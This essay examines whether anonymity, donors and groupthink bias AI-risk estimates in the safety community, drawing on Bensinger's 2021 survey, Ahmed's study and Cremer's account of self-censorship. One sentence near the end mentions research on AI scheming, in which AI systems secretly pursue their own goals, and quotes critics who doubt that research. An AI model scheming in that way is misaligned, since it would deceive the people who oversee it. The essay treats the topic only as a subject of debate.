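Rob Bensinger of MIRI suspected that the estimates people gave under their own names were too low. He reasoned that someone who calls a risk improbable but still worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a doomsday prophet. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. He removed the names before posting the 44 replies.

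He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first question, the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Neither question was about extinction, since humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved.

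A commenter on the results compared them with roughly fifteen earlier estimates, most of which were public, and found that they ranked about fourth highest. That fits the idea that people give higher figures when their names aren't public, but it doesn't explain why three earlier anonymous surveys produced notably lower answers. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

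Another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time. Its question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, so the answers should have been higher than Bensinger's, but the median was 10% and the mean 23%. The people who discussed the gap came up with several explanations that have nothing to do with names:

- Respondents knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high and that he worked at MIRI, so some may have adjusted their answers towards his.
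- MIRI staff, whose mean answer to his second question was about 80%, made up 5 of the 27 respondents who gave him an affiliation, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey.
- The other team offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger let people type any number.

Without MIRI staff and respondents who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's mean falls from about 40% to 28%, close to the other team's 23%. The difference in respondents therefore seems to explain much of the gap, and the effect of being named remains unknown. To measure that effect, a survey team would have to tell a random half of its respondents that it would publish their names.

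One person in the discussion did describe feeling the pressure. In 2020 they were uneasy about filling in a survey, even though they believed it was anonymous, because they were giving a 65% probability to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway, but in two conversations with people who might be put off, they later noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low figures. This is only one person's memory, but it suggests that even within the safety community some people feel pressure to sound less worried than they are.

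### Donors and shared beliefs in the safety community

There is pressure in the other direction too. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping movements concerned with humanity's long-term future have merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

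They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and takes a job building language models. At each step she meets more people who share the belief. A student who doubted it would probably have left along the way, so those who remain would look unanimous even if nobody had pressured them to agree.

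In an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, the study's lead researcher, said the community was not very big in 2022 but was very well funded. She said money reached universities through philanthropists and a $20 million pool of National Science Foundation grants, for work that many researchers consider pseudo-scientific. Ahmed is a critic and calls much of the interest hype. Her team's study explains how the community could make its members more worried, but doesn't measure whether it does.

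#### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest donor. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's history up to June 2026, it gave $5.6 million to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016 and pledged $55 million in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. Transformer reports that the funder has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

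The dataset's compiler found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, researchers now depend less on donors who fear extinction. But the compiler counted only about $335 million in individual grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, and governments gave most of it. The rest is less than the donor's $205 million, so the dataset probably misses many of the donor's grants. Some of the $205 million may also have gone to work that the compiler would not count as safety.

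#### An account of self-censorship

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" outlook. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. More than twenty people had reviewed it. Some, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared it would offend the donors they depended on. Others thanked the pair in private but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

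Several funders replied in the comments. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the critics had gone through and offered to fund similar criticism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned of angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of another fund said the fund was interested in paying for critiques. One reader thought the hostility was mainly due to the paper's quality, because it asserted too much without enough argument.

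Cremer did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and nobody in the exchange named a grant that a critic had lost. But even unfounded fears can lead researchers to censor themselves. The paper was about existential risk research in general, so the exchange is not evidence that anyone hid a low estimate of the risk from AI.

#### Conformity and the replies to it

Transformer adds that many safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise together, and that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. It quotes a team of scientists who compare research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with studies from about fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. The scientists argue that in both cases, researchers who sincerely hope or fear that something is true are prone to see it in ambiguous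 behaviour.

Defenders have reasonable answers. Donors in every field prefer applicants who share their aims, as one commenter on Cremer's post argued, using the example of an animal rights charity. Academics, too, form close circles and often marry each other. AI also changes so quickly that a result can be out of date by the end of a conference's three-month review. And Transformer published the criticism even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

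Bensinger's survey is also evidence against strong groupthink. Its 44 respondents came from a few closely connected organisations, yet their answers to his first question ranged from about 2% to 98%. Conformity may still affect what they take for granted, such as whether the problem is worth devoting a career to.

The community is isolated partly because of the academic stigma. When universities treated the subject as fringe, people who cared about it had to find their own money, forums and colleagues. They then had less contact with sceptics and less experience of peer review, which gave academics a better reason to distrust them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes addressing this with a code under which safety researchers would share their materials publicly and let outsiders check and challenge their claims.

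### Pressure and truth

Social pressure can explain why people voice or withhold a view, but not whether the view is true. If everyone in a department would publicly call extinction risk silly, whatever they privately thought, their statements would tell an outsider nothing about the risk. An outsider who learned of the pressure should ignore the statements, but would have no reason to treat them as evidence that the danger is real. Similarly, if a researcher whose donor fears extinction puts the risk at 20%, the grant is a reason to give that estimate less weight, but not to believe that the risk is zero.

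Statements that go against the views of the speaker's peers deserve more weight. An academic who admitted to being worried when colleagues considered the subject fringe and a safety researcher who gave Bensinger an estimate of only 2% both had little to gain by it. But their statements are better evidence that they were sincere than that they were right, since sincere people in both groups have reached opposite conclusions. Krueger may be right about why AI departments ignored the argument, and Ahmed about why it spread, but whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system depends on how such systems work.
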